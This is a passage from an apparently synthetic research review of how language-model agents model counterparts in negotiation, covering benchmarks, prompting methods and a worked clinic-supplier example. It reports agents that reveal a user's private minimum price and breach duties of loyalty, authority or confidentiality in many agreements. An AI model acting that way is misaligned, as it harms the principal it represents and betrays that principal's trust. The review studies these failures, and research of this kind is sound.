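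Lupu and colleagues asked models in that role to predict the eavesdropper's guess. All except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that the eavesdropper would crack the code on nearly every turn, but it did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted success even on the first turn, when the eavesdropper could only guess among 24 possible codes. Telling them in the prompt that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords made no difference. The clinic's agent would make the same mistake if it assumed that the supplier's agent could read its brief.

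The models that failed included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which were more capable than Llama in most other respects. That suggests theory of mind isn't just general ability, but all these models are now old, and the finding may not hold for current ones.

The experiment also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind questions. When this version took over one player's role in recordings of ten human games, it did slightly worse than the original Llama, both as eavesdropper and as partner. Ten games are too few to show that the training did harm, but there was no sign that it helped the model play better.

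Winning a game can also depend on factors unrelated to theory of mind. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyzes a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In Secret Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden minority, the rankings partly reflected which agents survived their opponents' invalid moves.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks measure the wrong ability. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behavior to that agent. A language model that can predict another agent's behavior may not use those predictions to adapt, although we usually assume that people will.

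Riemer and colleagues measured literal theory of mind as the percentage of moves a model predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind they used regret:

regret = the sum over all rounds of (reward from the best response − reward the agent received)

In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so choosing at random would give an average regret of 1 per round. The researchers also calculated the regret each player would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

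| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves correctly almost every time but still played about as well as chance. The small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played nearly perfectly but predicted poorly when asked, so its stated predictions may not have guided its play. This model was also much less reliable against an opponent that reacted to earlier moves, and its regret rose to 0.91.

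Telling Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move did not fully solve the problem. Its regret was still 0.24, three times that of a learning program that had to discover the opponent's habit. These models are old too, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still treats this "knowing-doing gap" as a serious objection to existing tests. Some newer tests, such as the one in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), require an agent to influence another agent's beliefs during a game, not just describe them afterward.

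For the clinic's agent, literal theory of mind would mean predicting that the supplier will refuse another price cut. Functional theory of mind would mean acting on that prediction by asking for early delivery instead. If the agent predicts the refusal but keeps demanding a lower price until the supplier leaves, its regret is still 30 points, because the clinic gets 40 points instead of 70.

A principal cares about regret, so functional tests ought to predict deals better. But they are weaker evidence that an agent models its partner. An agent that opens with an extreme price and concedes slowly could do well against many suppliers while treating them all alike. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define functional theory of mind by what it achieves and don't require an explicit model of the other agent.

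### Bargaining with a program

TERMS-Bench measures beliefs and results in the same negotiations. Each of 13 models took part in 1,800 negotiations, including some in which no profitable deal existed. Where one did exist, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached agreement at least 95% of the time. The other 12 differed more in their average share of the surplus, which ranged from 52% to 69%. GPT-4o-mini got 19%, less than a crude program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

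For every frontier model, the average error in the agent's beliefs stayed flat or rose over ten rounds of negotiation. The largest errors were about the program's stance. Selection may explain some of the rise, because easy negotiations end early and leave only harder ones in the later rounds. But a perfect Bayesian should learn something from ten rounds of offers, so the result fits the evidence that agents revise their early guesses badly.

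When Zhang and colleagues switched to Amazon products and prices, the ranking of eleven models by share of surplus stayed nearly the same (rank correlation of 0.90). Performance in one negotiation task therefore predicted performance in another, although in both tasks the models negotiated against the same program, which followed the same rules.

### Bargaining for a user

SovereignNegotiation-Bench most closely matches the clinic's relationship with its own agent. In the benchmark, an agent seeks a refund, a lower bill or a better price for a simulated user, who sets a minimum, keeps some facts private and must approve certain steps. The other side follows a script. It improves its offer if the agent produces relevant evidence, but if the agent reveals the user's minimum, it offers exactly that and no more.

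Liu counts an episode as a success only if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 open-weight models succeeded in 6% to 75% of 1,435 episodes. A careful rule-based agent succeeded in 92%, although its author knew how the scenarios were built. The models revealed the user's minimum in 2% to 80% of episodes. Adding one sentence that stated the minimum cut the rule-based agent's average gain from 70% of the best attainable to zero.

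These scores measure discretion much more than partner modeling. An agent could understand its counterpart perfectly and still fail by repeating a passport number to it. Liu also ran the models with reasoning turned off or set to low, and did not test the leading commercial models.

A score can predict which agent is better on average without showing a principal whether a particular deal is sound. In Liu's results, the rate of agreement and the rate of success had a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 17 models, so counting deals would have ranked the models well. Yet 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty.

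### What can distort a score

Sometimes the wording of a question gives away the answer. *Jev-ToM* (2026) notes that regularities in older datasets let models solve theory-of-mind tasks without theory of mind, and that small changes to the tasks exposed failures. In *InMind* (2025), which uses annotated human games of Avalon, a board game about finding hidden traitors, most of the 11 models relied on surface patterns in the players' language. Reasoning may reduce this problem, as *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues, but that paper's analysis of the standard benchmarks relies on others' published results for slightly older models.

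A model can also seem perceptive because its own priorities happen to match those of the person it is reading about, as happened with Li and colleagues' reader when its payoff table matched the target's priorities. NegotiationToM avoids this by giving the model no payoffs of its own. But its scores may then overestimate how well the clinic's agent will do, because that agent will have a payoff table it could project onto the other side.

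When the counterpart is another copy of the same model, success may depend on shared habits. In an extreme example from Decrypto, Lupu and colleagues wrote two simple programs that choose hints by word association, each with its own record of which words go together. With a large vocabulary of hints, each program played very well with a copy of itself, but most games between the two ended in misunderstanding. Language models showed no such gap when they played with each other. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest language model in games among models, but it was worse than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B at interpreting hints from people.

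Principals in these tests also have unusually clear-cut preferences. TERMS-Bench reduces a principal's wishes to one price limit, and PieArena adds up points across issues. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle to put numbers on their preferences and may refuse some trades altogether, such as safety for money. An agent that starts with an exact payoff table also doesn't have to learn what its own principal wants, which was the step that limited Project Swap. Liu's simulated user is a little more realistic, because it sometimes raises its minimum during the talks. Of the agreements that agents reached after such a change, 13% met the old minimum but not the new one.

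### GPT-5 against business students

PieArena's main result is surprising given so many low scores elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus across 68 negotiations. In a job offer with seven issues, the students took 53.8% across 40 negotiations, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The students had just been coached on cases of that type, while GPT-5 had help from a planning scaffold.

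The first result is a clear win for GPT-5. The second shows only that 40 negotiations didn't reveal a difference between GPT-5 and the students, not that they were equally good.

Zhu and colleagues also had pairs of students and pairs of identical models negotiate a similar job offer, and measured the joint gain over what both sides would have had without a deal. On a normalized scale, GPT-5 pairs averaged 0.96 and student pairs 0.87. But Claude Opus 4.5 pairs averaged 0.80 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 0.75 without a scaffold, both significantly below the students. So the finding that a model matched or beat trained students doesn't hold for every strong model of that period.

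The low scores on other tests don't contradict this result either. Most belong to different models, including the older ones that played Decrypto and the small ones in Liu's study. The tests also use different standards. Students fail to capture some of the available value, so an agent can beat them and still fall well short of the near-optimal strategy in TERMS-Bench, where the best models earned about three-quarters of what that strategy would have. An agent can also win while breaking the rules that Liu checks. GPT-5 does have weaknesses, such as rarely asking the right colleague for information on SOTOPIA-TOM.

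It's also unclear how much of GPT-5's success came from understanding the students. In a negotiation over one price, an agent can do well by holding firm and calculating correctly. GPT-5's calculations in PieArena were accurate 99.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4.1. The seven-issue case is better evidence of understanding, because the sides have to find trades. Still, the cases come from standard business-school material, so GPT-5 may have seen similar ones in training. A comparison with random packages would help, since random choice did nearly as well as the agents in Li and colleagues' scenarios. PieArena is good evidence that a strong model can bargain about as well as trained students in such cases, but much weaker evidence that the model knew what the students wanted.

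### Do scores predict deals?

No published study appears to report a correlation between theory-of-mind benchmark scores and negotiation results for the same models, with or without controlling for general capability. Combining existing studies doesn't help much because they have few models in common. PieArena and TERMS-Bench each tested 13 models, with no overlap, and TERMS-Bench and SovereignNegotiation-Bench share only Gemma 4 31B.

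The closest evidence on whether these benchmarks predict negotiation is a Japanese conference paper by Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues (2026). They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and six cooperative dialogue tasks, such as the word game Taboo and a conversation to find a mutual friend. Average dialogue performance correlated at 0.85 with *FANToM* (2023), which tests whether models can track who knows what in conversations that some characters partly miss, at 0.66 with ToMBench and at 0.45 with Hi-ToM. Only the FANToM correlation is statistically significant, because with seven models the threshold is about 0.75.

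Breaking the results down by question type makes these figures less encouraging. In Hi-ToM, scores on questions about where an object really is, which require no theory of mind, correlated with dialogue performance at 0.84. The correlation was slightly lower for questions about what a character believes (0.80), and was −0.08 for questions about beliefs about beliefs. In FANToM, scores on three types of question that require the same inference correlated with dialogue performance at 0.87, 0.72 and 0.59, so they can't all be measuring quite the same ability.

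Iseno and colleagues conclude that strengthening theory of mind in conversations would improve dialogue ability, but general capability could explain much of the pattern. How much it explains depends on the correlation between the object questions and the belief questions, which they don't report. If that correlation were 0.7, the partial correlation between belief questions and dialogue performance, controlling for object questions, would be 0.55, but it would fall to 0.19 if the correlation were 0.9. In all six tasks, both speakers also wanted the same outcome, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

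TERMS-Bench allows a rougher check within a negotiation. Across its 13 models, the rank correlation between the accuracy of a model's beliefs and its share of the surplus is about 0.36, well below the roughly 0.55 needed for statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues also had seven of the models run a simulated trading business that started with $100.

| Model | Error in beliefs about the program | Share of surplus | Final balance |
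|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60% | $110 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.218 | 69% | $443 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69% | $416 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 61% | $380 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 19% | $21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.260 | 64% | $410 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 64% | $396 |

Grok had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but barely made a profit, and one of its four runs ended in bankruptcy. Gemma and Gemini had the least accurate beliefs and roughly quadrupled their money. But the belief score weights the program's price limit, urgency and stance equally, and accuracy about the limit alone might predict earnings better. The agents also negotiated only a single price, so they had no priorities to discover.

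Researchers have begun to collect the right kind of data for other tasks. Mirakhor (2026) recorded eight theory-of-mind measures alongside ratings based on wins in over 8,700 games of Among Us, a game of hidden saboteurs, played by 21 families of models. A similar study of negotiation would need each model's score on questions about other people's priorities, its score on a general test, and its results in multi-issue bargaining against the same set of counterparts. With about 30 models, the study would have a good chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5. Finding enough models shouldn't be difficult, since Zhu and colleagues started with 326 candidates, although several models from one company would provide less evidence than as many unrelated ones.

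## Prompts and procedures that improve inference

Some methods for improving an agent's partner model change how the agent reasons about the evidence it has, while others get it better evidence. Researchers have tested the reasoning methods far more, mostly on stories and games that involve no bargaining.

### Answering from the other party's point of view

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, which splits a theory-of-mind question into two prompts. The first gives the model a story and asks which events a particular character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the original question. In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk without her seeing. A model given the whole story may answer that she thinks the cup contains oat milk, but it is unlikely to make that mistake if it is given only the events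 she saw.

On false-belief questions from the ToMi test, SimToM raised GPT-4's score from 26% to 88%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it to 74%. With GPT-3.5, combining SimToM's two steps in a single prompt was much less effective than keeping them separate.

Later results for SimToM were less impressive. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods, all using GPT-4o, on five benchmarks. GPT-4o averaged 65.4% with SimToM and 63.4% on its own. SimToM raised its score by 21 points on nested beliefs but lowered it by 16 on a benchmark about people interacting. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested SimToM and other prompts on three small open models and four benchmarks. SimToM was the best prompt in only one of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

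For some of these models, the main difficulty was using a correct belief. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B recognized characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behavior to 63.2%. Showing it similar questions with answers raised that accuracy to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behavior was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On another benchmark, about mental states that change over time, the three models scored between 14.5% and 42.2% even when given a correct table of those states.

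In a negotiation using SimToM, the clinic's agent would set aside everything the supplier's agent hasn't seen, mainly the clinic's brief and payoff table. This should help with second-order mistakes, such as assuming the supplier's agent already knows that delivery is the clinic's top priority. It reveals nothing to the other side and takes one extra call to the model. But these studies measured only answers to questions, so they don't show that SimToM leads to better deals.

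### Considering several guesses

An agent that writes down only one guess about the supplier may hold on to it too long. Several methods make the model keep competing guesses and score them as evidence arrives.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called thought tracing. The model writes four hypotheses about what someone is thinking and gives them equal weight. Each time the person acts, the model updates the hypotheses and rates how likely the action would be under each, on a six-option scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The ratings become the new weights. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the procedure tends to drop the low-weight ones and duplicate the high-weight ones. It also rewords hypotheses that have become too similar.

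Thought tracing raised GPT-4o's score on a reworded version of ToMi from 59.5% to 76.0%. But a negotiator mainly needs to infer goals, and all four models scored lower on questions about a person's goal when they used thought tracing. The drop was large only for Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 42.9% to 27.6%. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the other three models above their original scores.

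AutoToM also scores hypotheses, but it first decides which mental states and how many earlier steps to consider. It starts with the person's latest action and as few mental states as possible, has the language model estimate the relevant probabilities, and combines them by Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds another mental state, such as a goal, or looks one step further back. AutoToM averaged 80.9% on the five benchmarks where SimToM averaged 65.4%. Its developers warn that the probability estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, as they would be if the clinic's agent had to decide whether price was worth 50 or 60 points to the supplier. Stopping once the answer seems certain is also risky in a negotiation, because a single emphatic message about price could make the clinic's agent confident enough to stop before considering the earlier offers.

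Hypothetical Minds, the agent that Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built for multiplayer games, tests each guess by using it to predict what another player will do next. Each hypothesis has a score *V*, which changes after every prediction:

*V* ← *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. That takes four correct predictions in a row from a starting score of zero (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76), and one wrong prediction then cuts the score to 0.23. The negotiations that Li and colleagues ran lasted only about three offers per side, too few for any hypothesis to reach 0.7, so the agent would have fallen back on its newest guess.

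Hypothetical Minds has better evidence than the other two methods in one respect, because it acts on its guesses and researchers measured what it earned. It beat other language-model agents in most of the 30 scenarios across four games, including versions of rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. None of these games involved bargaining over several issues.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

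A language model can also have an ordinary program update its estimate of what the other side's principal wants. The program needs no training, and anyone can inspect its arithmetic. Bayesian teaching, which Qiu and colleagues used for flight recommendations, instead trains the model to do the updating itself.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, tested such a program in one of the six-party games designed by Abdelnabi and colleagues. GPT-4.1 agents negotiated for 24 rounds over five issues about a sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and only three to all six.

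To estimate what another party wants, the program goes through these steps:

1. It lists possible preferences. Each hypothesis gives every issue a weight and every option a value.
2. It scores the party's latest offer. The program assumes that parties start by asking for a lot and concede over time. An offer supports a hypothesis if, under that hypothesis, the offer is worth about as much as the party should be asking for at that stage.
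3. GPT-4.1 reads the accompanying message and reports which issue or option it concerns and whether the party favors or opposes it.
4. The program scores the message. If price has 60% of the weight under a hypothesis, the program gives a 60% probability to the party saying that price matters.
5. It multiplies the two scores by the hypothesis's previous probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

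With *h* for a hypothesis, *d* for the offer and *z* for what GPT-4.1 extracted from the message, the update is:

P(*h* | *d*, *z*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*z* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The offer's score is exp(−(*U* − *u*)² / 2*σ*²), where *U* is the offer's value under the hypothesis, *u* is the value the party should be asking for, and *σ* sets how much an offer's value can differ from *u*.

Konishi and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, running each 500 times. These are the results when all six agents used the same method:

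| Method | Deal acceptable to all six | Deal acceptable to at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 37% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 guesses the others' scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Program using offers only | 56% | 92% |
| Program using offers and messages | 62% | 89% |

Both versions of the program clearly beat prompting alone, but the messages added much less. The differences between the bottom two rows could be due to chance, and when only the leading party used the program, the two versions produced unanimous deals at almost the same rate (46% and 45%).

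Better estimates didn't reliably lead to more agreements. The leading party's mean squared error was 159 with the full method, which uses offers and messages, 163 with GPT-4.1's direct guesses and 189 with offers only. Although the direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the full method, agents that used them reached fewer agreements than agents with no estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helped because it was about equally accurate for every party. But the offers-only program had the most uneven errors and still did well, so that can't be the whole explanation.

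With prompting alone, someone proposed a valid deal at some point in 97% of runs, but only 76% of runs ended with one. The program may therefore help agents more with recognizing and keeping a valid deal than with finding one. It treats messages as broadly truthful, so it doesn't protect agents from bluffs. It also doesn't estimate reservation values. The results come from a single scenario.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, applied a similar idea to recorded negotiations between people over food, water and firewood. A language model rated how well the conversation fitted each of the six possible priority orders, and a program turned the ratings into probabilities. Cui and Lin measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.085, compared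 with 0.139 for treating all six orders as equally likely and 0.194 for a much larger model that reasoned about the question five times, with its answers counted as votes.

The method worked when the language model rated the whole conversation every time. Rating only the newest message and multiplying the ratings together never scored better than 0.176, which is worse than having no information.

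But Cui and Lin's better estimates hardly affected decisions. When the program's planner ignored the estimates and treated all six orders as equally likely, it matched people's decisions to accept or reject offers slightly better than before. The researchers also trained a model to write down its probabilities and then choose an action. Replacing those probabilities with the right answer changed its action on only 1.5% of turns. An agent can therefore report an accurate partner model without using it. Even a model that uses the right probabilities may gain little, as Zhang and colleagues found when they gave strong agents the correct Bayesian estimate.

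### One pass on the clinic's negotiation

Suppose the clinic's agent considers two possible sets of weights for the supplier and initially assigns them equal probability. In the first, price is worth 60 points and delivery 10. In the second, price is worth 10 and delivery 60. Training is worth 30 in both.

The supplier's agent then offers its own price, delivery halfway and training in May, and writes that price matters most. That offer is worth 95 points to a supplier that puts price first and 70 to one that puts delivery first. If the clinic's agent expects the supplier to ask for about 90 points, with *σ* = 20, the offer scores 0.97 under the price-first weights and 0.61 under the delivery-first weights. This raises the clinic's agent's confidence that the supplier puts price first to 62%.

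The message has a much larger effect. Under Konishi and colleagues' rule, a supplier that puts price first would send it with probability 0.6, and one that puts delivery first would send it with probability 0.1. Confidence that the supplier puts price first rises to 91%, mostly because of one sentence that the clinic's agent can't check.

Next, the agent looks for an offer that would tell the two possibilities apart. All three of these put training in May:

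| Offer | Clinic | Supplier, if price comes first | Supplier, if delivery comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery halfway | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| A: supplier's price, clinic's delivery date | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| B: clinic's price, delivery 40% of the way to the clinic's date | 70 | 36 | 66 |

The agent would learn nothing from making the halfway offer, because it is worth the same to both kinds of supplier. The agent should propose A, which is worth 70 points to the clinic and which the likelier kind of supplier would gladly accept.

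Suppose a supplier's agent would refuse A 20% of the time if price came first and 90% of the time if delivery did. A refusal would then lower the clinic's agent's confidence that price comes first from 91% to 68%, so it would still act on that assumption. If it had ignored the unverified sentence, the refusal would have lowered its confidence from 62% to 26%, and it would now try B. These percentages are its confidence about what the supplier's agent is pursuing. The clinic's agent should be less sure of what the supplier itself wants, because the brief may be wrong.

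### Reading priorities from offers alone

Language models can infer preferences well when offers are the only evidence and the prompt includes guidance on interpreting them. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, gave eight models one side's offers and the time left at each offer. The models had to estimate the weight of each issue and the value of each option. The prompt included two rules for interpreting the offers: early offers reflect what a party really wants, and a party cares less about the issues on which it changes its position often.

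The offers came from 60 negotiations between programs that conceded in human-like ways. The researchers compared the models with two classical estimators. One of these gives an issue more weight each time its value stays the same from one offer to the next, especially early on. The other looks for the same pattern across groups of offers. The table shows how closely the estimated ranking of all possible packages matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match:

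| Negotiation | Best language model | Best classical estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Holiday | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Fruit | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Island | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The table somewhat overstates the language models' performance, because it compares the best of eight language models with the better of two classical estimators, and no single language model was best throughout. The language models had a clearer advantage in estimating how many points each package was worth. The best of them had a smaller error than both classical estimators in four of the five negotiations.

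This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose reader got the other side's top priority wrong about half the time, but the tasks were very different. Kuru and colleagues' models had no payoff table of their own to project onto the other side and no messages to mislead them. The offers followed regular patterns that the prompt had explained. There were also more offers, with negotiations that ended in agreement lasting about ten rounds.

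The measures differ too. Suppose the clinic's agent estimates the supplier's weights as 35 for price, 25 for delivery and 40 for training, when the true weights are 60, 10 and 30. The agent has the supplier's top priority wrong, but the values it calculates for all possible packages would still correlate with the true values at about 0.89.

A useful follow-up would be to add Kuru and colleagues' instructions to the prompt for Li and colleagues' reader. If its accuracy rose, it had probably been failing to interpret the offers. If not, the offers may have contained too little information, or the messages and the reader's own table may have interfered. The test would measure only inference, as did Kuru and colleagues' experiment, in which nobody used the estimates to negotiate.

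### Estimating before seeing one's own payoffs

Li and colleagues suggest remedying projection by having the model commit to a hypothesis about the other side before it sees its own payoff table, but they didn't test this.

The clinic's agent needs its payoff table to negotiate, so a separate copy of the model, given only the list of issues and the transcript, would have to estimate the supplier's weights. The negotiating agent would then receive that estimate along with its own table. SimToM worked better as two prompts than as one, which is a reason to keep the steps separate.

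The clinic would give up no privacy or bargaining power, since all this happens on its own side. But the benefit would probably be modest. If the earlier rough estimate is right, removing projection would raise accuracy on the top priority by 7 to 10 percentage points. The copy could also infer the clinic's priorities from the clinic's messages and might then project them. The negotiating agent might revise the estimate toward the clinic's weights after seeing the table, so the program should keep the original estimate for comparison.

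### Asking questions and offering a choice

Better reasoning can't reveal what the other side's principal wants if the transcript doesn't contain the evidence, so the simplest remedy is to ask. Shah and colleagues found that active listening and probing made up 30% of the strategies people used when bargaining over a house, but less than 5% of those used by each of the four small models tested. They didn't measure whether asking more would have improved the models' deals. Training a small model to choose its own questions greatly improved its film recommendations, but its simulated users answered sincerely, which the other side in a negotiation may not do.

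Asking the supplier questions seems most promising for compatible issues such as the training month. Li and colleagues' agents usually got these wrong, and the supplier has little reason to lie about them. What it says about its lowest price would be much less reliable.

Asking also gives information away. If the clinic's agent keeps asking about delivery, the supplier's agent can guess that delivery matters most to the clinic and charge more for it. Asking about every issue in the same way would reveal less.

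The clinic's agent could propose A and B together instead of asking, and let the supplier's agent choose. Negotiation teachers call these multiple equivalent simultaneous offers, because each is worth the same to the proposer. A supplier that puts price first would choose A, and one that puts delivery first would choose B. A false choice is riskier than a false answer, because the chosen package can become the deal. A supplier that cared most about price but chose B to mislead the clinic could end up with 36 points instead of 90.

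Offering the menu can also reveal the clinic's private priorities. If the supplier's agent realizes that A and B are worth the same to the clinic, it can infer that the clinic would concede the whole price range for 60% of the delivery range, which means the clinic's weights for delivery and price are in the ratio 50 to 30. The agent still wouldn't know the clinic's reservation value, but it could choose A and also ask for a slightly later delivery date. Making the two packages slightly unequal would make the ratio harder to infer precisely.

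Li and colleagues' agents could propose only one package per turn, so their experiment can't show whether menus of several packages help. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gives some reason for caution, because its template for pairing each concession with a demand brought deals no closer to the Pareto frontier. But that template had agents trade on what they already believed, while a menu also gives them new evidence.

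### Proving a limit

The clinic's agent needs proof, not just better questions, to establish whether the supplier really can't go below full price. A neutral platform could hold the instructions the supplier gave its agent and check whether they forbid any deal below full price. This would expose an agent that lied about its instructions or invented a limit, but not a supplier that wrote a false limit into the instructions.

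In the earlier choice between full price and the halfway price, reliable proof would be worth about 8 points to the clinic if the claim has a 46% chance of being true. Without proof, the clinic does best by paying full price, which gives it 70 points. With proof, it could pay full price when the limit is real and insist on the halfway price when it isn't, for an average of about 78 points.

A supplier with a real limit would also benefit from proof, because the clinic would no longer be tempted to treat the limit as a bluff. A flexible supplier would prefer that the platform not check. But if every supplier with a real limit offers proof, the clinic can infer that a supplier that refuses is probably flexible.

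Proving its true reservation value is much riskier for the supplier, because the clinic could then offer exactly that. A platform could avoid this by taking both sides' reservation values in confidence and disclosing only whether any deal would satisfy both. It should answer only once per negotiation. Otherwise, an agent could keep changing its own figure and asking again, and could find the other side's limit to within a point on a 100-point scale in seven questions.

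True information improved results for Claude Opus 4.7 in TERMS-Bench and for the agents in Yao and colleagues' resource game. But in both cases the researchers supplied the information, so neither side had to decide whether revealing it was worth the risk.
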